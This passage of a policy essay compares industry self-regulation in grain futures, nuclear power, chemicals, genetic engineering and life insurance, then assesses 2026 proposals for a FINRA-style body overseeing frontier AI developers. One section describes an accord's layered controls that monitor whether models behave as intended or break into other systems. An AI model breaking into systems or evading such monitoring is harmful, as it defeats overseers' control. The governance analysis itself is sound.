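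The states take roughly the position the Eighth Circuit took in 1903, when it relied on the plain words of a gambling statute. They can also draw on Brandeis's distinction between a trade on the exchange and a customer's agreement with his broker. The 1974 Act seemed to make that distinction obsolete for futures, but the Sixth Circuit's ruling allows something like it to return for sports.

### The position in December 2026

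The CFTC has been writing rules quickly while the courts decide. In late November it finished a rule that moves event contracts to the futures reporting system from 29 January 2027 and makes exchanges collect data on traders' identities, according to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026). The GFA had needed the same kind of information before it could say who was trading wheat. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) reports that on 3 December the agency proposed strict rules on advertising to the public.

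On 4 December the CFTC approved its main rule, which sets out when an event contract is contrary to the public interest and takes effect 60 days after publication. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC proposes new rules for events contracts on prediction markets* explains that the version proposed in June largely accepted contracts on the final result of a game. freewritings.law's *Sports speculation and the public interest* (2026) lists the kinds the agency viewed less favourably, including contracts on a single action within a game, on physical altercations and on school sports. Contracts on pure chance, such as a spin of a roulette wheel, were very likely to fail because their prices contain no information. This test is easier to apply than one based on a trader's secret intention, but it allows much of what most people would call betting.

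New Jersey has asked the U.S. Supreme Court to review its defeat in the Third Circuit. On 7 December Kalshi asked the justices to wait. ReadWrite's *Kalshi concedes circuit split but asks Supreme Court to wait* (2026) reports that the company accepts that the appeals courts disagree but wants the Court to take account of the new rule first. Gouker's *Kalshi Doesn’t Want SCOTUS To Take Case Yet, But Nevada Does* (2026) reports that Nevada wants the justices to take up the issue now. Kalshi has an obvious reason for delay, since each new federal rule makes it look more as though the CFTC is already regulating these contracts effectively. But the agency's rules cannot settle what Congress meant by a swap in 2010. If the justices take the case, they can decide whether the states or the federal government have the power to classify these contracts as gambling without deciding whether the contracts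 are gambling.

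## Whether other industries followed the same path

Wheat futures were chosen as a case because they survived, so everything the exchanges did beforehand can look like a cause of their success. Onion traders had a clearing house too, and Congress still banned onion futures in 1958. A fairer test is whether similar measures helped other industries that the public distrusted. Nuclear utilities and chemical makers set up programmes to police their own members, and molecular biologists suspended some of their own experiments. Life insurers faced nearly the same charge of gambling as the exchanges and did much less to police themselves, yet they won the most secure acceptance of the four.

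### Nuclear power

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards alongside stricter federal ones. That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that they fund and whose board consists mainly of utility chief executives. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) described how INPO worked when it considered INPO as a model for the oil industry.

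INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on the site, and one or two more writing and reviewing its report. A third of the team were permanent inspectors and a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest worked at other companies' plants and came for that one inspection. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at maintenance, training and the plant's record of correcting its own mistakes. INPO avoided writing the reports as checklists because it did not want plants to fall into ticking boxes.

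INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or 4. Once a year INPO's president gathered the 26 utility chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. Any executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner for everyone else, INPO announced only the plants with a 1. A 5 meant shutting the plant down, and no site had received one since the late 1980s.

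Bad grades also cost utilities money. Utilities insured damage to their own plants with a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which could see INPO's grades and charged lower premiums for plants with good ones. No utility had ever left INPO, and one that did would have had to show the insurer that somebody else was supervising it just as closely, or risk losing its cover.

Utilities accepted this because an accident at one plant could ruin them all. Joseph Rees's 1994 study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, quotes officials who remembered that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before 1979. The danger was financial as well as political, because the Price-Anderson Act, which limits a plant owner's liability for an accident, also makes the other reactor owners contribute to the bill. The blogger Jack Devanney calls this a "suicide pact". Even so, some members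 challenged INPO in its first five years, and a review by senior executives led to it getting more authority, according to a presentation published by the research centre CSIS.

The case of Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania established INPO's power. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The company's response did not satisfy them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut. A panel of industry experts convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO provided much of the criticism, but the government ordered the shutdown, whereas Secretary Jardine had only a threat to use in the dispute over clearing in Chicago.

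Safety improved, with the oil spill commission reporting far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a rate of radiation accidents one-sixth of that in the 1980s. The improvement was not all due to INPO, since the NRC tightened its own rules after 1979 and operators gained experience. The Union of Concerned Scientists has complained that INPO did not inspect some plants sceptically enough and that the industry pays for its own inspections. But utilities had a commercial reason to cooperate, because plants that avoid breakdowns sell more electricity. An INPO executive estimates in Camacho (2026), *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

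Public acceptance did not improve in the same way. The oil spill commission thought that the reaction to Three Mile Island had kept the industry from expanding for more than thirty years. Cost also mattered, since utilities had begun cancelling reactor orders before the accident. INPO could do little to change public opinion because it kept its grades secret and removed the plant's name when it circulated lessons from an inspection. This probably made operators more candid, but it meant the public could not use INPO's work to judge the plants. Accidents were public wherever they happened, including those abroad that no American inspector could have prevented. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan stopped the nuclear revival that many had expected in the United States and hastened Germany's exit from nuclear power.

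INPO's influence over the industry may now be weakening. As of April 2026, every American utility with a nuclear plant was still a member, but only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer federal inspections. This argument is risky if, as Peach Bottom suggests, companies listened to INPO partly because the NRC backed it.

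### Chemicals

In 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's reputation was already falling, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it dropped from 30 to 14 percent. In the industry's own polls, most people did not distinguish one company from another. Nash found that trade associations' environmental codes appear in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or unsafe.

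The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted such a code, Responsible Care, in October 1989, following a Canadian programme of 1985. Every member had to accept ten principles and more than 100 management practices. The code required companies to have programmes for reducing waste but did not say how much to cut. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed themselves, and the association had never expelled one for falling short. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Part of the reason for the lack of expulsions was that antitrust law discourages competitors from punishing one another.

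Some scholars expected the code to work anyway, because executives would shame laggards at meetings and pass on good methods. Others expected companies to join to improve their reputations and do little. King and Lenox could test these predictions because a federal law required plants to report their toxic emissions from 1987 on. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The firms in the programme, 130 in 1990 and 160 by 1996, owned about a third of the plants.

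They added up each plant's emissions of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of the same size in the same branch of the industry would normally emit that year:

relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

They put the result on a standard scale. A plant with a positive score was dirtier than its peers, and a fall in the score from one year to the next counted as improvement. The table shows how much membership changed yearly improvement after 1990. A negative number means members improved more slowly.

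| | Members compared with non-members | Each firm or plant compared with itself |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | −0.045 | −0.070 (not significant) |
| Plants | −0.021 | −0.009 (not significant) |

The left-hand column suggests that joining did a small amount of harm, since 0.045 is about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes. But members might have differed from other firms in ways the data did not record, so the right-hand column compares a firm's progress as a member with its own progress as a non-member. Only the few firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996 could contribute to this comparison, so its estimates are imprecise. The study therefore provides good evidence that the programme did not speed up improvement, but only weak evidence that it slowed it down.

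Comparing the years before and after 1990 also counts against the programme. Total toxic emissions from the industry fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members. King and Lenox wonder whether Responsible Care drew critics' attention to the firms outside it. Members may also have made their easy cuts earlier, or reported their emissions more honestly and so looked dirtier by comparison. The figures do not cover accidents or worker safety, which the code was also supposed to improve.

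The firms that joined tended to be large and well known, and they polluted more than other firms of their size in the same business. Well-known companies had reputations to protect, and heavy polluters could hide among more respectable members. The Chicago exchange gave manipulators similar cover as long as it rarely enforced its rule against corners.

The oil spill commission viewed Responsible Care more favourably and cited an analysis that credited the programme's success to peer pressure. King and Lenox's figures are better evidence on emissions. The association later tightened the programme and, according to the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, began to require outside audits. But a former member of its public advisory panel writes in *Environmental Ethics* that the association abolished the panel in 2000.

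Peer pressure was much stronger in nuclear power. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, note that INPO had fewer firms to watch, that government regulation limited competition among them, and that the NRC served as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO also did not lobby for the industry, whereas the chemical association had existed since 1872 largely to protect its members from regulation. The oil spill commission thought that combining lobbying with safety work was a serious mistake in the oil industry. The American Petroleum Institute both lobbied for oil companies and wrote safety standards that the government adopted as regulations, and an industry representative told the commission that those standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator". From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones,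 though many of the same companies worked in both.

### Genetic engineering

Biologists themselves raised the alarm about genetic engineering. By 1973 they could join DNA from different organisms (recombinant DNA), and some of them feared they might turn a harmless microbe into one that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to stop certain experiments until a conference could assess the dangers. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists everywhere observed the moratorium.

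The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. The library counts 150 scientists, while Time's *Doomsday* lists 134, along with a handful of lawyers and 18 reporters. The participants had little data, and some prominent ones objected, but the conference concluded that the research should resume under strict guidelines. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of American biology, issued guidelines in 1976 and made compliance a condition of its grants. Congress never passed the restrictive law that many scientists had feared.

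Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, says scientists won the public's trust because they raised the problem themselves, even though this held up some of their own work, and settled it in front of reporters before an organized opposition had formed. Berg was the conference's chief organizer, so his favourable verdict is unsurprising, but his explanation is plausible. Chancellor Tuley suspected the Chicago Board of Trade's motives when it asked courts to shut down its competitors, but scientists who stopped their own experiments were much harder to accuse of self-interest.

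Berg adds that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health. Asilomar is therefore a limited test of self-restraint, because scientists accepted rules for a danger that turned out to be small and never had to choose between keeping those rules and giving up the research for good.

The trust did not extend to food. American genetically modified soybeans began arriving in Europe in 1996. That year the British government, after years of saying that beef was safe, admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. British supermarkets soon promised to remove modified ingredients from their own products. The European Union stopped approving new modified crops in 1998 and did not resume until 2004. Berg found it paradoxical that some countries banned modified plants and animals from their food supply while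 accepting drugs made with the same techniques.

This is less paradoxical from the customer's point of view. Diabetics needed the insulin made by modified bacteria, but modified soya was no better for shoppers than ordinary soya, which was still on sale, and the gains went mainly to farmers and seed companies. In Suchman's terms, the drug had pragmatic legitimacy and the food had very little.

The Asilomar conference left modified food off its agenda, along with biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Berg defended this by saying that these possibilities were far in the future and that the meeting lasted only three days. InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* notes that public interest groups did not take part. Inviting them probably would not have persuaded shoppers to accept modified soya two decades later, because the companies selling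 it had made no sacrifice of their own and were asking shoppers to trust food regulators. Berg doubted that another Asilomar could settle the argument over modified crops, because that argument involved commercial interests and moral disagreements that a discussion of laboratory safety could not resolve.

### Life insurance

Many Americans in the early nineteenth century thought it was wrong to make money from a death through life insurance. Reason's *When Buying Life Insurance Was Deemed Immoral* describes their objections, drawing on the sociologist Viviana Zelizer's *Morals and Markets* (1979). Some people thought that insurance turned a solemn event into a business deal, or showed a lack of trust in God. Others feared that it would encourage murder, as fire insurance had encouraged arson. Wives, whom the policies were supposed to protect, were among the strongest opponents, and many saw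 the payment as "blood money".

Sales then rose quickly, from 15 companies with less than $5 million of insurance in force in 1840 to 43 with almost $205 million in 1860. Zelizer accepts that city life increased the need for insurance, because a farmer's widow could keep the farm but a clerk's widow had no way to replace his wages. She thinks this was not enough to overcome the moral objections. From the 1830s companies talked less about money and more about duty. They told men it was selfish to leave their children to starve, and sent agents to say so in person. In *Human Values and the Market* (2010), a translation of a 1978 article, Zelizer adds that putting a price on death did not strip it of its sacred character, and that buying insurance became a new ritual for facing death.

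The law helped separate insurance from gambling. *The Inversion of Morals in Markets* (Quinn, 2006) explains the rule of insurable interest, which requires a policy's beneficiary to have more to gain if the insured person lives. A wife could insure her husband, but a stranger could not. In *Warnock v. Davis* (1881), a man had promised nine-tenths of his policy to a trust association that was paying his premiums, and the U.S. Supreme Court let the association keep only what it had spent. Ten years later the Pennsylvania Supreme Court called speculative life insurance one of the most objectionable forms of gambling and noted that it sometimes led to murder.

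Insurers could thus point to strangers who bet on a death as worse rivals, as the Chicago exchange pointed to bucket shops. But a similar ban on speculators would have ruined a futures market. An insurer with ten thousand policies can predict roughly how many holders will die in a year, so it doesn't need anyone to bet against them. Elevator owners all lose at once when wheat falls, so their hedges depend on speculators. Judges could therefore ban speculators from life insurance without harming families, while the exchanges had to defend speculation. Courts could also check a family relationship far more easily than a trader's intention to deliver grain.

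Murphy argues in *Investing in Life* that earlier historians exaggerated the clergy's opposition to life insurance. *Selecting Risks in an Anonymous World* (2008), also by Murphy, argues that companies first hired agents to vet applicants the directors did not know, rather than to win over reluctant customers. Her history of the industry emphasizes two practical changes. A New York law of 1840 let a wife insure her husband's life and, within limits, protected the money from his creditors. After the financial panic of 1837, investors would not put up capital for new insurance companies, so founders created mutual companies, which belonged to their policyholders and needed little capital but many customers. Both changes fit the timing of the boom better than a gradual shift in attitudes does. They do not rule out Zelizer's account, because the mutual companies still had to persuade people and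 may have done so with moral appeals.

Insurers also used the law against each other. Older companies with shareholders lobbied New York for protection from the mutuals, and from 1849 the state required newcomers to have $100,000 in capital. Twelve companies from other states left New York, and Murphy largely blames these laws for a decade of stagnant sales. This was the kind of control over entry that Stigler described, although some of the mutuals were unsound. Massachusetts and New York created insurance departments in the 1850s, which made the public more confident that companies could pay.

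The departments did not prevent trouble. Between 1868 and 1877, 98 companies went out of business, and outright failures cost policyholders $35 million. The surviving companies increasingly sold tontine policies, which put part of each premium into a fund shared only by holders who were still alive and still paying after 10, 15 or 20 years. The industry had worked hard to escape the charge of betting on death, but buyers of these policies gained when others died or fell behind on their payments. In 1905 about two-thirds of all policies were tontines.

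That year a New York legislative inquiry, the Armstrong Committee, exposed lavish spending and lobbying by the large insurers and criticized the state's insurance department for allowing abuses. New York banned the tontine policies in 1907 and limited how companies could invest and lobby. Insurance in force rose from $20 billion before the hearings to almost $46 billion by the end of the First World War. Wartime inflation accounts for part of the increase, but strict regulation did not frighten customers away, and Murphy thinks it reassured them.

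The moral question returned over the sale of existing life insurance policies. In 1911 the U.S. Supreme Court let a sick man sell his policy to his doctor to pay for an operation, in an opinion by Holmes, who had also written *Christie*. During the AIDS epidemic of the 1990s, companies began organizing such sales on a larger scale. Investors paid dying people cash for their policies and earned more if the sellers died sooner. Quinn describes how some people called this a godsend and others an abomination. Ordinary life insurance remained respectable, much as wheat futures have during the dispute over sports contracts.

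### The conditions compared

The table below lists five conditions that seem to have helped the Chicago exchanges. Several entries are judgment calls, and a handful of cases cannot prove much. Self-regulation changed members' conduct most when the government could punish those who ignored it. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, had no such backing, and its members improved no faster than other firms.

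Nuclear power met most of the conditions without winning public acceptance, while life insurers met fewer and won it. A sixth condition, whether customers can see what they gain, may matter more than any in the table. Millers could hedge with futures and widows received life insurance payouts, but electricity from a reactor is the same as electricity from a coal plant.

| | Worse rival | Shared exposure to one member's failure | Power to expel | Government backing | Independent data | Result |
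|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain futures | Bucket shops | Chains of default; shared by rule from 1926 | Yes, but rarely used against manipulators | Federal law from 1922 | Yes, from 1923 | Accepted and legally protected |
| Nuclear power | None the public recognized | Very high | In effect, through insurance | Strong | NRC inspections; INPO's grades secret | Safer plants, little expansion |
| Chemicals | None | Reputation only | Yes, but unused by 2000 | None for the code | Public emissions reports from 1987 | No faster improvement by members |
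| Recombinant DNA research | None | High, since a ban would have hit every laboratory | No, but grants at risk | Federal guidelines from 1976 | Little in 1975, plenty later | Research resumed and spread |
| Modified food in Europe | None; ordinary food was the rival | High | No | Approvals frozen 1998–2004 | Companies supplied much of it | Widely rejected |
| Life insurance | Bets on strangers' lives | Moderate | No | State laws from 1840, supervision from the 1850s | State examiners; 1905 inquiry | Accepted, then closely regulated |

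## Proposals for a self-regulatory body for frontier AI

The institute that inspects American nuclear plants has no legal power over the utilities that fund it, and they heed it partly because a federal regulator backs it. Federal law, by contrast, requires brokerage firms to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that writes their rules, inspects their books and can put them out of business. Between April and July 2026 a law student, Google, the head of Google DeepMind and the US Treasury Secretary all worked on plans for a similar body to oversee frontier AI. By early December none of the plans had become law, and the largest developers were instead working through a list of voluntary commitments they had made at the White House.

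### How FINRA works

Congress built securities self-regulation in stages. In 1934 it required stock exchanges to register with the new SEC and discipline their own members. But many dealers traded shares by telephone, outside any exchange, so no exchange could expel them. The Maloney Act of 1938 let these dealers form associations under the SEC's supervision. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, compared the government's part in self-regulation to a shotgun "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use", which he hoped never to fire. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in 1939. In 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange and became FINRA.

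Membership was voluntary at first, but staying out was expensive because the 1938 Act let members deny outsiders the wholesale discounts that dealers gave each other. Some firms stayed out anyway, and the SEC eventually had to supervise them itself. In 1983, Congress finally required nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join.

The AI proposals borrow heavily from the current arrangement between FINRA and the SEC, which Thomas (2026) describes in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. More than 3,000 firms belong to FINRA, and their fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's. FINRA drafts the rules, and the SEC has final authority over them. Major changes go through public comment and often take a few months, while minor ones take effect on publication and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them.

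FINRA's staff inspect firms and investigate suspected violations. They can seek fines, repayment to customers, suspension or a permanent bar. A firm that loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. Futures brokers have a similar body, the National Futures Association, which the CFTC has supervised since the early 1980s.

### FINRA's record

Industry money lets FINRA hire people whom the government could not afford, and its rules can change faster than statutes. Thomas reports that the SEC has compared this model with other designs and has consistently concluded that its expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh the risk of capture. The SEC has a stake in this conclusion, because without FINRA it would have to do the same work out of its own budget. But Congress would have to find that money, so low cost is still a serious argument for the model.

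The worst episode came in the 1990s. Share prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. A dealer on Nasdaq, the electronic market the NASD owned, might offer to buy a share at $20 and sell it at $20.25, keeping the difference. If a rival dealer offered to sell at $20.125, someone buying 1,000 shares would save $125. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that, for 70 of the 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares they studied, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in an odd number of eighths. The gap between the buying and selling prices of those shares could therefore hardly fall below 25 cents. Soon after newspapers reported the finding, dealers in several of the best-known shares began quoting odd eighths again.

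The NASD was supposed to police these dealers. In 1996 the SEC censured it for failing to look into signs of the practice and for letting large dealers influence its disciplinary work. Dealers who undercut the others had received angry telephone calls. The NASD agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years, and the dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle with investors. Thomas counts the case as a lesson learned, since the SEC responded by requiring more public members on the governing board. The case also offers a lesson about data, because two academics exposed the practice with a file of price quotations, while the NASD had inspectors and access to its members' records.

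Thomas also mentions Bernard Madoff, whose fraud prompted FINRA to open an office for whistleblowers. He thinks an AI body would have an easier job, because a fraudster can hide among thousands of brokers but not among a dozen AI developers. But Madoff was well known in the industry and had chaired Nasdaq's board. The SEC had also examined his firm and missed the fraud, so a federal agency might not have done better.

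Complaints about FINRA have continued. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, quotes Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, who thinks that some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it. The consultancy SLCG found that in the first year FINRA could label brokerages "restricted" to warn off investors, it never did so, although at least 13 firms seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises lawyers who sue brokerages, so it has a reason to find fault, but its findings can be checked against public records.

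The Nasdaq case is the most relevant to AI, because the large dealers all gained from the practice they were supposed to report. A rule that made developers test a model for three months before release would cost every large developer money, so they might be as reluctant to enforce it on each other as the dealers were to report the practice.

### The proposals of April to July

Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, published his first article on 29 April in Lawfare, a site about law and national security. He argued that competition was making developers less careful. Anthropic had dropped a safety guarantee for new models, explaining that it made little sense to bind itself while competitors were "blazing ahead", and OpenAI had cut the time it spent on testing before release. Each developer might prefer that all of them test more, but any that did so alone would risk falling behind.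 Thomas wanted Congress to solve this collective action problem by requiring every developer above a certain size to join the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary association to which most of the leading developers already belonged. The Forum would write the rules, and a new federal agency would supervise it.

Events in June made the idea more attractive to the companies. The Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, and the company temporarily disabled them. OpenAI made significant changes to its next model at the government's request. Both companies called the measures excessive, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. Informal negotiations later ended both restrictions.

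Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal regulation that month. Google proposed a body with FINRA's structure, which it called a "FARO". It wanted the rules to cover foreign models too, and hoped that countries would eventually accept each other's test results. OpenAI wanted to build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the office in the Commerce Department that evaluates AI models.

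In mid-July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published an essay proposing a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. The body would decide which models counted as frontier models and test them, working with national laboratories on national security. Its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source AI community. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved useful, the government could require them for any model on sale in the United States. Hassabis told the news site Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year.

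Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who agree on little, both called the proposal thoughtful. Even David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, who usually opposes regulating the industry, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, objected to the voluntary stage. He wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory testing and independent audits of whether companies had met the standards.

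Two cases from the history of American self-regulation support Bengio, though they are too few to establish a rule. In both, the voluntary stage lasted for decades. Membership in a self-regulatory body became compulsory for securities dealers only 45 years after the Maloney Act. Electricity companies formed a voluntary council on grid reliability in 1968, after a major blackout, but its standards became legally binding only in 2007, after another blackout had cut off power to some 50 million people.

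Days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. The plan would let Wall Street firms, which feared cyberattacks, and AI developers help set safety standards. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. Bloomberg did not report what tests the body would run, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued on 23 July that such choices would decide whether a regulator of this kind worked.

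A week later, Thomas (2026) made most of those choices in his second Lawfare article, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. His proposed body would for now cover any developer with a model trained using at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold that only a handful of models had passed. The supervising agency, which he would build out of CAISI, could change the threshold, but the members could not, because they would have an interest in where it was set.

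Between April and July he also changed his mind on two points. He had first given every member firm a seat on the board, but now wanted the members to elect the industry's representatives, with independent governors outnumbering them by two or three. (FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.) Each independent governor would need majority support from both groups. He had also wanted developers to pay fees, but now preferred a levy on the companies that sell computing power, so that no single developer's money would matter too much. The budget would have to be large, since he estimated that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year.

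### What the companies and the White House did instead

OpenAI announced on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) also quotes Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, who two days earlier had accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepted that AI needed guardrails but disagreed about who should write them.

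Later that month The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. Thomas had written in April that statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight separated a body like FINRA from voluntary self-regulation. Without them, the planned authority would be closer to the Chicago Board of Trade before 1922 than to FINRA, but unlike the Board of Trade it would have no trading floor from which to exclude people.

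On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it breaks into other systems
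- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from all the others

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly about standards. The accord created no legal duties but left room for later laws, and Trump called it morally binding. *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reports that Trump wanted "tremendous self-regulation" and that House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short, though there was no settled way to enforce them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

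The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who used to run the SEC. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also chooses its own auditor, and until the signatories agree on common standards, the auditors may check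 different things.

Two days before that meeting, the Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small exchange, asked the SEC to approve AI safety standards that would require a yearly independent examination and public reports on companies' AI risk policies, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). If approved, these standards would have more legal force, because stock exchanges, like FINRA, are self-regulatory organizations whose SEC-approved rules bind the companies under them. But a company that dislikes the standards can list its shares on another exchange.

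### A developer that refuses

The nearest equivalent to a developer that has trained a powerful model and will not let outsiders test it is a member of the Chicago Board of Trade around 1926 who refused to open his books to the committee that policed members' conduct. The exchange could expel him, though it rarely used this power against its rich members. He would then lose his place in the wheat pit and the commissions he earned there, and he could not start a rival pit because federal law had closed off trading outside approved exchanges. His customers would take their orders to another broker, and nobody else would lose much.

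In 2026, a brokerage that refused to give FINRA its records would face suspension and then expulsion. Because the law requires FINRA membership, expulsion would end the firm's business with the public, subject to appeal. Its customers could move their accounts to another firm.

Under Thomas's design, the developer would be subject to the rules whether or not it wanted to join. The body's staff would first have to learn that the model existed, which is harder than catching a broker, whose trades leave records with other brokers. Companies that sell computing power might notice a very large training run, however. The rules would also cover models used only internally, so a developer could not avoid the tests by keeping its model off the market. If the developer disputed a finding, the two sides would try to settle. If they failed, the body would hold a formal hearing, and the developer could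 appeal to the body's board, then to the supervising agency, then to a federal court.

Meanwhile the body could suspend the model and impose fines, and if it did nothing, the supervising agency could act itself. Thomas does not settle whether a suspension would stay in force during the appeals. If it did not, a developer could keep selling the model for most of its commercial life before the appeals ended. If the developer had published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody could recall them.

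A suspension would also be harder on customers than the closure of a brokerage. A hospital that had built its booking system on the model could not move it to another provider the way an investor moves shares to another broker. A regulator might therefore hesitate to use its strongest penalty, much as the Grain Futures Administration could not credibly threaten to close the Chicago market. The regulator would probably rely mostly on Thomas's lighter penalties, such as extra tests or closer monitoring.

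A developer could refuse to take part in most of the other plans with few consequences. In the first stage of Hassabis's plan, for example, it could choose not to submit its model. The table lists the main differences between the plans.

| Plan | Date in 2026 | Government supervisor | What a developer risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | April, revised in July | New federal agency | Suspension of the model, fines, in extreme cases a ban on operating |
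| Hassabis | July | Federal government | Nothing at first; later, the US market |
| Bessent's plan | July | SEC | Not settled |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | September | None | Criticism, or exclusion from the group |
| White House Accord | 29 September | None, though a task force follows progress | Unspecified "consequences" |
| Long-Term Stock Exchange | 1 December | SEC | Presumably its listing there |

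The government would still have the powers it used in June, when export controls forced Anthropic to disable its models. It could hold those powers in reserve in case self-regulation failed. But it had designed export controls to keep technology from foreigners, and neither of the companies it dealt with that month knew in advance what would satisfy it.

### What would replace the pit and the clearing house

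Members of the Chicago exchange had reason to follow its rules because it could shut them out of a market they all needed and, after 1926, because they all lost money if one of them defaulted. Applying this to AI is an inference, and the comparison fits only partly.

AI developers sell to their own customers rather than to each other, so a developer would not lose sales if an association expelled it. The closest thing they have to a shared market is the supply of chips and cloud computing. Thomas would forbid cloud companies to offer a foreign model unless the self-regulatory body had certified it, and Congress could apply the same rule to American models. This would probably be a stronger means of enforcement than any the exchange had, since large models need a lot of computing power to run. But some of the largest cloud companies also develop AI or have invested in developers, so they would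 be policing their rivals or their own investments. Thomas also suggests that federal agencies buy only from developers that follow approved standards, which would matter to companies with large government contracts but hardly at all to those that sell mainly to consumers.

The second hold is harder to copy. When Ames defaulted in the earlier example, the members of the clearing house lost $4,000 of their own capital. If one developer's model shuts down a hospital network, the hospital's patients suffer first, and a rival developer may gain customers. Rivals share some political risk. After the government acted against Anthropic's models in June, it put similar pressure on OpenAI. But their position is closer to that of the chemical companies, which shared a bad reputation and little else, than to that of the nuclear utilities, which by law share the cost of an accident.

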